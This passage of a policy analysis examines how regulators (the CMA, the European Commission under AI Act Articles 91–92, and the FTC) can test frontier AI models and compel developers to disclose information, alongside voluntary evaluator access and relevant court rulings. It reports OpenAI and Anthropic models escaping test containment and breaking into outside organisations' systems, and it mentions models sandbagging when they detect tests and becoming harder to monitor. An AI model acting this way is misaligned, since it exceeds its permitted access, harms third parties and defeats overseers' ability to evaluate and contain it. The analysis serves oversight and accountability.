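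By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, though it could have started one without telling the public.

### Access that companies grant by agreement

Some AI companies have voluntarily given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) agreements covering METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

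The table compares these arrangements with the two legal powers. The last entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are inferences from the fact that the access rests on an agreement.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who can redact | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordered by the CMA | The CMA, after discussing a draft with the company | The CMA, within legal limits on disclosure | The CMA, after considering confidentiality claims | The CMA |
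| Evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission; its experts must keep what they learn confidential | The Commission, after considering confidentiality claims | The Commission |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement; access is similar to an employee's | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | Anthropic, within narrow limits | Presumably either side, as the agreement allows |
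| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Each assessor, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI, for confidential information | Presumably either side, as the agreement allows |

The public may learn more from the voluntary arrangements. METR can publish a critical report on Anthropic even if the company dislikes it, while an expert appointed by the Commission can't publish confidential findings and must leave any action to the Commission. People who work inside a company for months may also notice problems that nobody thought to include in a formal order, such as a safety team whose warnings go unanswered.

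Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued agreement. Anthropic might be least willing to continue if METR had found something serious. Ending the arrangement at that point would look terrible, which gives METR some protection, but a little-known evaluator at a little-known company would have much less.

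The two companies also chose their evaluators, and other developers don't have to give any evaluator access. METR's terms aren't typical even at Anthropic, which gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. The scopes OpenAI agrees with its assessors could leave out an important subject, and a reader of an assessor's report might not notice. A law could close some of these gaps by requiring companies to give evaluators access and not to withdraw it because of a critical finding. It could also leave evaluators free to publish, perhaps with an authority settling disputes about redactions.

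### What ordered tests add and what they miss

An authority that can order tests can give every developer's model the same test under the same conditions. Companies now choose many of their own tests and report them in different ways, so it is often hard to tell whether one model is safer than another or was just given easier tests. Since no developer could opt out, the comparison would include those with the most reason to refuse.

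Tests also make written answers more reliable. If a company reported under oath that its safeguards held up during long conversations, evaluators could test the claim by running a thousand of them. They wouldn't need to test every answer, because a company that knows any of its answers could be tested has a good reason to be careful.

A test result that shows a danger is usually much stronger evidence than one that shows none. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, as two did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, it has that ability, at least under those conditions. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions. It may also have detected the test and performed below its ability. An authority that announced a model had "passed" could easily give false reassurance, so it should publish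 what methods it tried and how much effort it put in.

Testing a model also cannot show what people at the company knew. Evaluators might discover that a safeguard fails in one conversation out of fifty, but they would need internal documents to find out whether managers had seen the same figure before release. It would therefore make sense for an authority to order documents first and use them to decide what to test, starting with any result that is missing from them. An authority could also run a test first and then ask for every document about the failure it had found.

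Slowness is another weakness, though perhaps a fixable one. Article 92 covers only the model in question, so the Commission would need a separate access decision for each of five developers. A company could release a new model while the Commission was still choosing experts. The Commission could save time by preparing standard decisions and tests in advance and reusing them for each major model.

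The shortage of experts will probably be harder to fix. Good evaluators need to know how to get the best performance out of a model, and AI companies pay such people very well. The CMA acknowledges in its guidance on searches under a warrant that its officers may need to bring technical specialists with expertise it lacks. The European Commission has given itself several ways to appoint outside experts, but the number of people who can do the work is limited.

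Many of those people already work with the companies. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the Commission would have to consider those relationships before appointing it. If the Commission applied its independence criteria strictly, it might exclude the evaluators who know the models best. If it applied them leniently, it might appoint an evaluator that hesitates to criticise a company that could later refuse it access. In Britain, a company can be made to pay for an expert report, which saves the authority money but doesn't increase the number of experts. If the company also chooses the expert, the expert may have a reason to soften its criticism.

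An authority that hires outsiders for most of its testing still needs some specialists of its own to decide what access to demand, recognise badly designed tests and notice when a company's explanation doesn't fit the results. With only a few specialists, it would probably do better to run a small number of tests well than to order many that it couldn't properly interpret.

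## Information demands about frontier AI safety in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the European Commission and the FTC began demanding information about the safety of frontier AI models. The Commission used a new power that closely resembles one in EU competition law. The FTC sent subpoenas designed for investigating suspected lawbreaking, although it could have started another 6(b) study. Both asked about incidents in which AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. By early December, neither had published anything the companies had told them.

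### The summer incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* calls the breach the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Later that summer, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

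OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed the incidents and informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). No regulator appears to have known about either incident before the companies disclosed it. The victim of a break-in may notice it without knowing that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was. Outsiders therefore depended heavily on the developers to explain what had happened.

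The news about Hugging Face came days before the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for model providers. If the Commission had wanted details from OpenAI in July, it would have had to rely on the company's cooperation.

### Article 91 beside EU competition law

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The Commission doesn't need to suspect a breach first. It can also request information on behalf of the Act's scientific panel when the panel needs it for its work. At least a third of the panel's members must support such a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office could therefore put the same questions to every leading developer, much as the Commission questions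 a whole industry in a sector inquiry.

The table compares Article 91 with Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which covers the Commission's information requests in competition cases and sector inquiries. The penalties come from other articles of the same two laws.

| | Regulation 1/2003, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the Commission can ask | Any firm or association of firms | The provider of the model concerned |
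| What it can ask for | All information necessary for its duties under the regulation | Documents that the Act makes providers keep; other information necessary to assess compliance or for the panel's tasks |
| What a request must state | Its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the penalties for false answers | The same |
| Who may answer | The firm's legal representatives or authorised lawyers | The same |
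| What may come first | No formal step | A "structured dialogue" with the provider |
| Penalty for a false answer | Up to 1% of yearly turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalty for no answer | None for a simple request; fines and daily penalties if the Commission has demanded the information by decision | The same maximum as for a false answer |

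The article on information requests in the Commission's competition cases and the one on requests from the AI Office share some nearly identical wording. Both require a request to state "the legal basis and the purpose of the request". Both also let lawyers answer for their clients, who remain fully responsible if an answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The biggest difference is whom the Commission can question. In its pharmaceutical inquiry, it questioned the makers of both original and generic medicines, so it could compare their accounts of the same settlement. Article 91 lets it demand information only from the model's provider. A cloud company, an outside evaluator or the victim of a break-in may well want to help, but the Commission can't use Article 91 to compel them.

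Article 91 also doesn't distinguish between simple and binding requests. It says that providers "shall supply" the information, and the Act allows a fine if they don't. The AI Office seems to have adopted the two steps of competition procedure anyway. It called its first requests "simple", and according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send an unresponsive company a second request before the company risks a fine. Starting with a simple request avoids unnecessary arguments with willing companies, but it also gives unwilling ones more time.

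### The August requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The rules it enforces for the most advanced models cover risks including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. This could help it check companies' answers, since an employee could report an incident that their company had left out.

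The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who has dealt with the Office on behalf of model providers, describes the requests from the recipients' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler found the Office's approach before August very cooperative. By the time of the requests, the Office expected providers to have prepared their documents and checked whether their models counted as posing systemic risk. Those whose models did had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

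The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv about the requests two days later. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, but wouldn't say which. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately say whether the Commission had contacted them. The questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
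- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

On 1 September, Virkkunen added in writing that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies meet their obligations. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported this. Its headline, that the EU was seeking information from dozens of companies after a series of incidents, could mislead, because most of those companies seem to have been asked about copyright rather than safety. According to Euractiv, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.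 The safety questions went only to some of the most advanced developers.

Neither group was representative of the industry. The AI Office chose the copyright recipients because they appeared to have fallen short. Virkkunen said the office had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them in recent months. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it makes developers harder to compare. If the AI Office learned about one developer's security from a formal request and another's from friendly meetings, only the first account would be backed by the threat of penalties.

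### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss loss of control over models and whether they were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told its members the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

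According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. Nobody has published them, so it isn't clear whether the companies left out something important or the AI Office wanted more detail. Either way, voluntary cooperation did not give the AI Office everything it thought it needed, even from companies that had reported the incidents themselves.

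*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

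Some reports date the questions about the breaches to October, while Uuk and the Commission date them to late November. Most likely, the AI Office sent general security questions in August, asked about the breaches by early October and followed up in November.

According to the Commission, the companies had to report "all instances in which models breached containment". Asking for all instances is much better than asking about incidents already in the news, because it could reveal escapes that never became public. The answers will depend on what counts as a breach. If a model gained access to the internet for a few minutes and did nothing with it, one company might report a breach and another might class it as a configuration error, which would make the second company look safer than it was.

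OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December, and a Commission spokesperson said it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unnamed people had told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies and could open them in December or January. If it does, the request for information will have turned into an enforcement case, and the companies will probably become more guarded.

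### Whether the AI Act covers models that nobody has released

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any power over the summer incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the Commission can ask how a company protects the models it sells, but may have no authority over a more capable model it is still testing.

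The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research itself. Article 55 gives this argument some support. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' development, as well as from their sale and use. It would be odd for the law to mention development if providers could ignore everything that happened during it.

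However, Article 55 applies to a model's "provider", and a company becomes a provider by putting the model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe. The Commission could argue that a company that uses the same risk procedures for all its models has broken the rules if those procedures failed badly. The company could reply that its duties apply to each model separately. Both readings are plausible, and only a court can decide between them.

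A third possible argument is weaker. It is that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into a real company has reached the real world. But the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so the phrase probably doesn't include an accident.

The dispute hasn't prevented the Commission from gathering evidence so far, because both companies answered. But the Commission may request only information that it needs to assess compliance or that the scientific panel needs for its work. A less cooperative company might therefore refuse to discuss an unreleased model, arguing that the Act doesn't apply to it. A legislature writing a new inquiry power could avoid this by stating that the power covers models in development. Otherwise an authority might have to argue about its powers while a company was testing a dangerous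 model.

### Checking what companies declare

Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for much stronger follow-up in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk, the signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and orders to take models off the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in evaluations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations.

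The signatories were right about the weakness. The threat of a fine will deter most deliberate lies, but the AI Office can fine a company for a false answer only if it discovers that the answer was false. To check evaluation results, the AI Office could ask for the raw records or, under Article 92, run the tests again. The cloud company's bills would be the obvious check on computing power, but Article 91 doesn't let the Commission demand them from the cloud company. It could ask the developer for its copies, which would be better than a bare figure but would still come from the company under scrutiny.

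The letter's signatories wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, while the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents had affected the EU. The signatories may have had good evidence, but a written answer from the companies, backed by penalties, would be more useful than a confident public letter because officials could rely on it when deciding what to do.

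Verification also takes people. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The scientific panel adds 60 part-time experts. Most come from universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, but a few have closer ties to AI companies. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has an agreement with OpenAI to assess its models. Such members are probably among the best at writing questions that are hard to evade, though the AI Office would have to be careful about letting them judge the answers. Members must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

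### How a civil investigative demand differs from a 6(b) order

The FTC used civil investigative demands, not 6(b) orders, to seek information about the summer incidents. The two differ in when the FTC can send them, what they are for and how much the public eventually learns.

A civil investigative demand depends on a suspected violation, so the FTC must tell the recipient what kind of conduct it is investigating and which legal provision the conduct may have broken. In 2025, before either incident, the FTC could have started a 6(b) study of how developers contain their models, but it could hardly have sent a civil investigative demand about break-ins that hadn't happened.

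Civil investigative demands also differ from 6(b) studies in purpose. The FTC uses the demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*), so its lawyers will look for facts that help prove or disprove a violation. A 6(b) team can study practices that are legal but dangerous, and compare several companies without building a case against any of them.

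The public also sees less of an enforcement investigation than of a 6(b) study. The FTC generally can't release what it receives through a civil investigative demand without the company's consent, although there are exceptions for court cases and Congress. Outsiders can read any evidence in the court papers if the FTC sues or settles, but they may learn nothing if it quietly drops the case. A 6(b) study normally ends in a report, and the FTC published the full text of its chatbot order, so anyone can criticise its questions. The questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October are not public.

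Civil investigative demands do have advantages. They let the FTC take testimony, and because they are exempt from the Paperwork Reduction Act, the FTC could send them to ten or more organisations without first asking for public comments.

### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology might pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

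The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later, on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and documents about privacy policies, according to Curi. Much of this came from one unnamed source, although an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas themselves to CBS News.

The request for marketing materials makes sense under consumer protection law, which lets the FTC act against companies that deceive their customers. The FTC will want to compare what each company said publicly about safety with what its staff wrote privately. If a company had advertised strong safeguards while its engineers were warning that test environments leaked, the FTC might have a case.

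Consumer protection law fits the break-ins themselves less well. The victims were outside organisations, and they wouldn't be complaining about a faulty AI product they had bought. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some past cases, but it might still struggle to explain how an attack by an unreleased model deceived or unfairly harmed consumers. It can still ask for incident records now, but this difficulty affects which questions its lawyers will pursue. They could easily drop the question of whether the next model will be harder to contain, for example, because the answer wouldn't help to prove a violation.

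Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", and found no public statement from Anthropic. On the day of the demands, eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. A company facing several cases has good reason to answer carefully, because an admission in one could hurt it in the others.

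On 26 October, in the most recent known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC would not say which companies. It also planned to send demands to more organisations, including third parties. It didn't name them, but the hacked organisations and outside evaluators would be obvious candidates. The FTC could then compare a developer's account of an incident with an account from someone else, which the Commission can't demand under Article 91.

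Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day, before a planned stock market listing. It told them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models, while the FTC itself was saying very little.

By early December the FTC did not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or any findings from the investigation. FTC chairman Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. This reporting requirement, rather than the FTC's subpoenas, may help the US government learn of the next incident sooner.

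### How the demands do on new facts, timing and reliability

It is too soon to say whether either set of demands has revealed facts that are new to outsiders. The AI Office now has two companies' answers about every escape they know of, some of which may not have been known outside the companies. The FTC may obtain internal messages that show what managers knew before the incidents, just as it obtained documents for its study of AI partnerships. The AI Office can act on the answers without publishing them, but legislators, other regulators and other developers would need to see the evidence to learn from it.

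So far, the public has learned mainly what the authorities are asking about. The Commission has been more open. Virkkunen described the topics in an interview and two speeches, and the Commission published a summary of its questions about the incidents. A future inquiry could, with few drawbacks, publish its questions in full and, after receiving the answers, the total number of incidents. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure from the total, so it would be better to include more developers.

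Both authorities moved quickly by the standards of market inquiries. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, and had replies about the incidents from both companies within about 100 days of those first requests. The FTC was still collecting data for its study of companion chatbots nine months after issuing its orders. The comparison somewhat favours the AI Office, because it was asking only two companies about a few specific subjects and already had some documents from them. To publish findings as fast as the CMA did in its voluntary review of foundation models, the AI Office would have to publish by 8 January 2027, though it has no duty to publish anything.

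The two authorities have different ways of making answers reliable. The FTC can question an executive under oath and show them an email that contradicts their written answer. The AI Office can threaten a much larger fine and, if it doubts an answer about a model, ask for access and test the model. By early December, neither had publicly completed such a check, so the evidence is still mainly what the companies have written about themselves.

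Penalties also cannot make a company report incidents it has not noticed. If new models are becoming harder to monitor, a developer could honestly report three escapes when there had been five. The Commission was therefore wise to ask about monitoring as well as the number of incidents.

### Before the harm or after it

The FTC gathered its evidence after harm had occurred, and civil investigative demands more or less guarantee that order. The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins after they happened. But its August questions about model theft, outside evaluators and monitoring concerned future risks, and a company could have answered them without ever having had an incident. Those questions are the closest any authority has come to a compulsory inquiry into frontier AI safety before harm occurs, though they went to a limited group and the answers remain secret.

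Evidence gathered after one incident can still reach authorities before the next. Uuk reports that Virkkunen expects more incidents like the Hugging Face breach. If the AI Office learns that both companies' models escaped through the same kind of weakness, it could warn other developers within days, without waiting for a formal case. Neither authority appears to have announced such a warning. An enforcement case makes a warning harder to issue, because officials have to avoid prejudging the outcome and the company's lawyers will object to anything that sounds like a finding.

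The larger difficulty is that both authorities concentrated on the two companies that had reported incidents. Officials could not ignore a known break-in, but another developer may have had similar escapes and kept quiet. After seeing OpenAI and Anthropic receive subpoenas, repeated demands from Brussels and the threat of fines, its lawyers might well conclude that silence is safer. The FTC says its investigation also covers other companies, which may reduce the problem. An authority could reduce it further by asking every frontier developer, on the same date and with the same definition, to disclose all its containment breaches. A company could then no longer avoid the question by not reporting incidents.

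## Limits on what an authority can demand: courts, confidentiality and political control

An authority that asked every frontier developer to disclose all its containment breaches would be putting a broad question to companies, most of which it didn't suspect of wrongdoing. American courts have allowed demands of that kind since 1950. EU courts also give authorities broad discretion, but they examine more closely how an authority explains and words its questions. No court appears to have ruled on a compulsory question about dangerous AI, so the older cases are the best guide.

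### American courts and demands made without suspicion

The leading American case began when the FTC ordered salt producers to stop certain trade practices. The FTC accepted their compliance reports but later demanded new ones to check that they were still complying. The government went to court to enforce the demand and lost twice before the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those decisions in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Court held that the FTC may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that the FTC does not lose a power by leaving it unused, so a developer couldn't object to a 6(b) order about frontier safety merely because such an order was new.

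The salt companies had already broken the law, so it was unclear whether the ruling also covered companies that had not. The FTC's line-of-business programme tested this in the 1970s. In August 1975 it ordered 450 of the largest American manufacturers to report their revenue, costs, profits and assets for each line of business. The FTC wanted to see which industries had unusually high or low profits to help it decide where to investigate. It also ordered about 1,100 companies to answer a survey on market structure. Of these companies, 180 in the first group and 390 in the second asked the FTC to withdraw its orders.

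In *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, enforced both sets of orders. The companies argued that *Morton Salt* applied only to focused investigations. The court disagreed, quoting the Supreme Court's remark that an agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. It judged the relevance of the information demanded by the general purpose of the survey. A company that complained of the burden had to show that complying threatened to disrupt or unduly hinder its normal business. The trial judge had heard evidence from a handful of companies and found that even the highest cost estimates were trivial compared with their operating budgets.

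A large AI developer would find it hard to challenge an FTC order as irrelevant or too disruptive. If the FTC said that it was studying how developers detect and contain dangerous behaviour in their models, most test records would be relevant, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue could hardly claim that collecting them would disrupt its business. A start-up with thirty employees might have a better argument. The FTC's main risk would be drafting an order too vaguely. An order to report "all risks" could be too indefinite, because a company would never know when it had finished answering, so it would be much safer to order a list of every occasion on which a model got unauthorised access to a network.

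The line-of-business orders also made companies produce figures they didn't already have, by recalculating their results using the FTC's market categories, which often didn't match their own. An AI authority could similarly make every developer count incidents by one definition. Ordering a new model evaluation would be harder to defend under section 6(b). In *Morton Salt* the justices warned that the FTC could not demand as a "report" anything the word doesn't reasonably cover, and an experiment on a model probably isn't a report.

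The FTC won, but not until almost three years after it sent the orders. The GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that the programme had been in litigation. When it approved a fourth round of data collection, it told the FTC to start weighing the benefits against the costs. The FTC now usually sends orders to fewer than ten companies, so it would face fewer opponents. But in a study of five frontier developers, a long court fight with one could leave the study without a fifth of its evidence.

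### When a demand looks like retaliation

American courts are much more likely to block an authority's demand if they think it is punishing somebody for speaking. In November 2023 Media Matters, a non-profit media watchdog, reported that companies' advertisements on the social network X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded its records until federal courts stopped them. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand while investigating whether advertisers had colluded in boycotts. The demand covered twenty categories of information, including details of the group's editorial methods, its budgets and its communications with other organisations. It did not include the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

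Media Matters sued, and in August a district judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the article. On 23 October, in the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of the three judges refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed. Normally the recipient of such a demand can't challenge it in court until the FTC sues to enforce it. The judges thought Media Matters could probably sue earlier because the demand was already doing damage. Other groups had stopped talking to Media Matters, which had also held back from reporting on some of the FTC's work. As evidence of motive, the judges cited Ferguson's hiring of senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters.

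The ruling is fairly narrow. The judges stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". According to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel, the third judge called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", and the FTC warned that the block could undermine government investigations more broadly.

It is also the last ruling in the case. The appeals court heard arguments in April 2026, and within days the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other organisations that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The FTC told the court that its settlements with advertising companies had resolved the matter. Media Matters replied that the agency seemed to be trying to avoid losing, according to MediaPost's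 *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*. The two sides settled on 4 May. The FTC promised not to send a comparable demand, according to Bensur's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* (2026). Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory", but the appeals court never decided whether the FTC had retaliated.

Five days before the settlement, the Supreme Court had made it easier to challenge subpoenas early, in a case about a New Jersey state investigation. It held unanimously that a subpoena for sensitive information about a group's donors caused an immediate injury, even though no state court had yet ordered the group to comply, according to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026). The Court decided only that the group could go to federal court. It did not rule on whether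 the subpoena was valid, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges*.

These cases would rarely help a developer that wanted to keep its test results from an authority, because handing over a log of failed safeguards doesn't usually deter speech. The cases could help if the authority asked for a company's messages to journalists, or questioned only the developer that had criticised the government. Asking every developer the same questions would make retaliation harder to allege. Independent evaluators and campaign groups have more to fear from a broad demand than developers do, because they rely on the trust of people inside AI companies, who may stop talking to them if they think a government agency will read the messages.

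### What the EU's courts require

The EU's main cases on information requests come from investigations of suspected infringements, so they need some adapting before they can be applied to a general inquiry. The oldest limit concerns self-incrimination. Orkem, a French chemical company, challenged a demand for information about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that companies have no general right to silence. They must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if these help the European Commission build a case against them. But the Commission can't force a company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. The Court therefore allowed questions about the circumstances of producers' meetings and who attended, but struck out some about the purpose of the companies' actions on price.

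Under that rule, the Commission could ask a developer which tests it ran before releasing a model, what the results were and who saw them. It would be harder to ask why the company released the model without reducing a known risk. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, so an honest answer might admit an infringement. The Commission could often find the answer in internal documents instead. An authority in a country without such duties would be freer to ask why, since the company would have no infringement to admit. American companies have no right against self-incrimination, although their executives do as individuals.

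In March 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision demanding information from HeidelbergCement because the Commission's statement of what it suspected was too brief, vague and general. The Commission had inspected cement companies in 2008 and 2009 on suspicion of a cartel, and in 2011 it sent them a very long questionnaire seeking details of a large number of transactions over ten years in twelve countries. The Court was less willing to excuse the vague statement because the Commission had already been investigating for more than two years when it demanded the information. By the time of the judgment, the Commission had closed the cartel case for lack of evidence.

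A request that gave its purpose as "systemic risks from general-purpose AI" and then asked a hundred pages of questions could fail for the same reason. A purpose such as "whether models can leave their test environments, and how developers find out" would be much safer and would probably produce better answers. The Court took account of how much the Commission already knew, which should help an authority just starting to look at a new danger. In a general inquiry the authority would have no suspected infringement to describe, so it would have to explain what it was trying to find out and why.

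Meta's case concerned how much irrelevant material an authority may collect. In 2020 the Commission ordered the company to hand over all documents handled by three managers that contained certain phrases. According to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023), these included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and Meta could be fined €8 million a day if it refused. Meta said such common words would inevitably bring in irrelevant and private documents. The Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information* reports that Meta also said it had given the Commission more than a million documents since 2019.

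Meta lost its challenge to a European Commission request for information at the EU's General Court (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20*, 2023). Such a request is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when making it, that the information might help it determine whether the suspected infringement had happened, according to university slides by Alessi (2026). The General Court declined to assess the necessity of the request as a whole, and Meta appealed on this point among others (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-496/23 P*, 2024). Under that ruling, a company in Meta's position has to argue about individual search terms. In February 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the higher court, recommended rejecting the appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal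 of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to.

Meta did win one concession. After an interim court order, the Commission agreed to examine documents containing sensitive personal data in a virtual data room. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU court urged to reject Meta appeal* describes the procedure, in which a few officials read the documents with Meta's lawyers present before deciding which ones to put on the case file. Despite the dispute, the Commission finished one of its investigations, and in November 2024 it fined Meta about €798 million over Facebook Marketplace.

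If the courts applied the same test to an AI inquiry, an authority could probably search a safety team's messages for words such as "escaped" or "jailbreak". The company would have to explain which search terms could not possibly help. If the authority won that argument, it would receive a great many documents, and someone would still have to identify the important ones.

### Trade secrets and sharing between authorities

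Confidentiality doesn't normally excuse a company from answering. In the line-of-business case, the D.C. Circuit called the companies' worries about publication premature, because the FTC had not yet decided to publish anything that would identify them. The court added that even a valid claim to confidentiality would not justify withholding information from the agency. Companies are protected instead by rules on what the authority may do with their answers.

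Confidentiality rules are fairly strict. The FTC is banned from publishing trade secrets. British law makes it a crime to disclose protected information about a business without legal grounds, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Before the CMA discloses such information, Part 9 of the Enterprise Act requires it to consider leaving out anything that would be contrary to the public interest to disclose or might significantly harm the company's legitimate business interests. In the EU, Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to use information from a sector inquiry only for the purpose for which it was collected.

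The restrictions on sharing could cause problems in an AI emergency. Article 12 of the same regulation lets the Commission and national competition authorities exchange confidential evidence, but they do so to enforce competition law. If Commission officials studying AI competition found a report of a dangerous model, they couldn't simply hand it to the AI Office as evidence. The AI Office would probably have to ask the developer for the report, which would take time and alert the company. The FTC can share confidential material with other law enforcement agencies that promise to protect it and use it only for law enforcement, so this power doesn't cover sharing with a government laboratory that tests AI models.

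The AI Act's confidentiality rules are better suited to frontier AI. Article 78 protects source code as well as trade secrets, and requires authorities to respect public and national security interests. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality agreement. This power could matter a lot because most leading developers are American.

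### When the answer is itself dangerous

If an authority asks a developer to report every serious safeguard failure from the past year, a complete answer might describe a method that others could reuse to get the model to help with a biological weapon, or a security weakness that criminals could use to steal the model.

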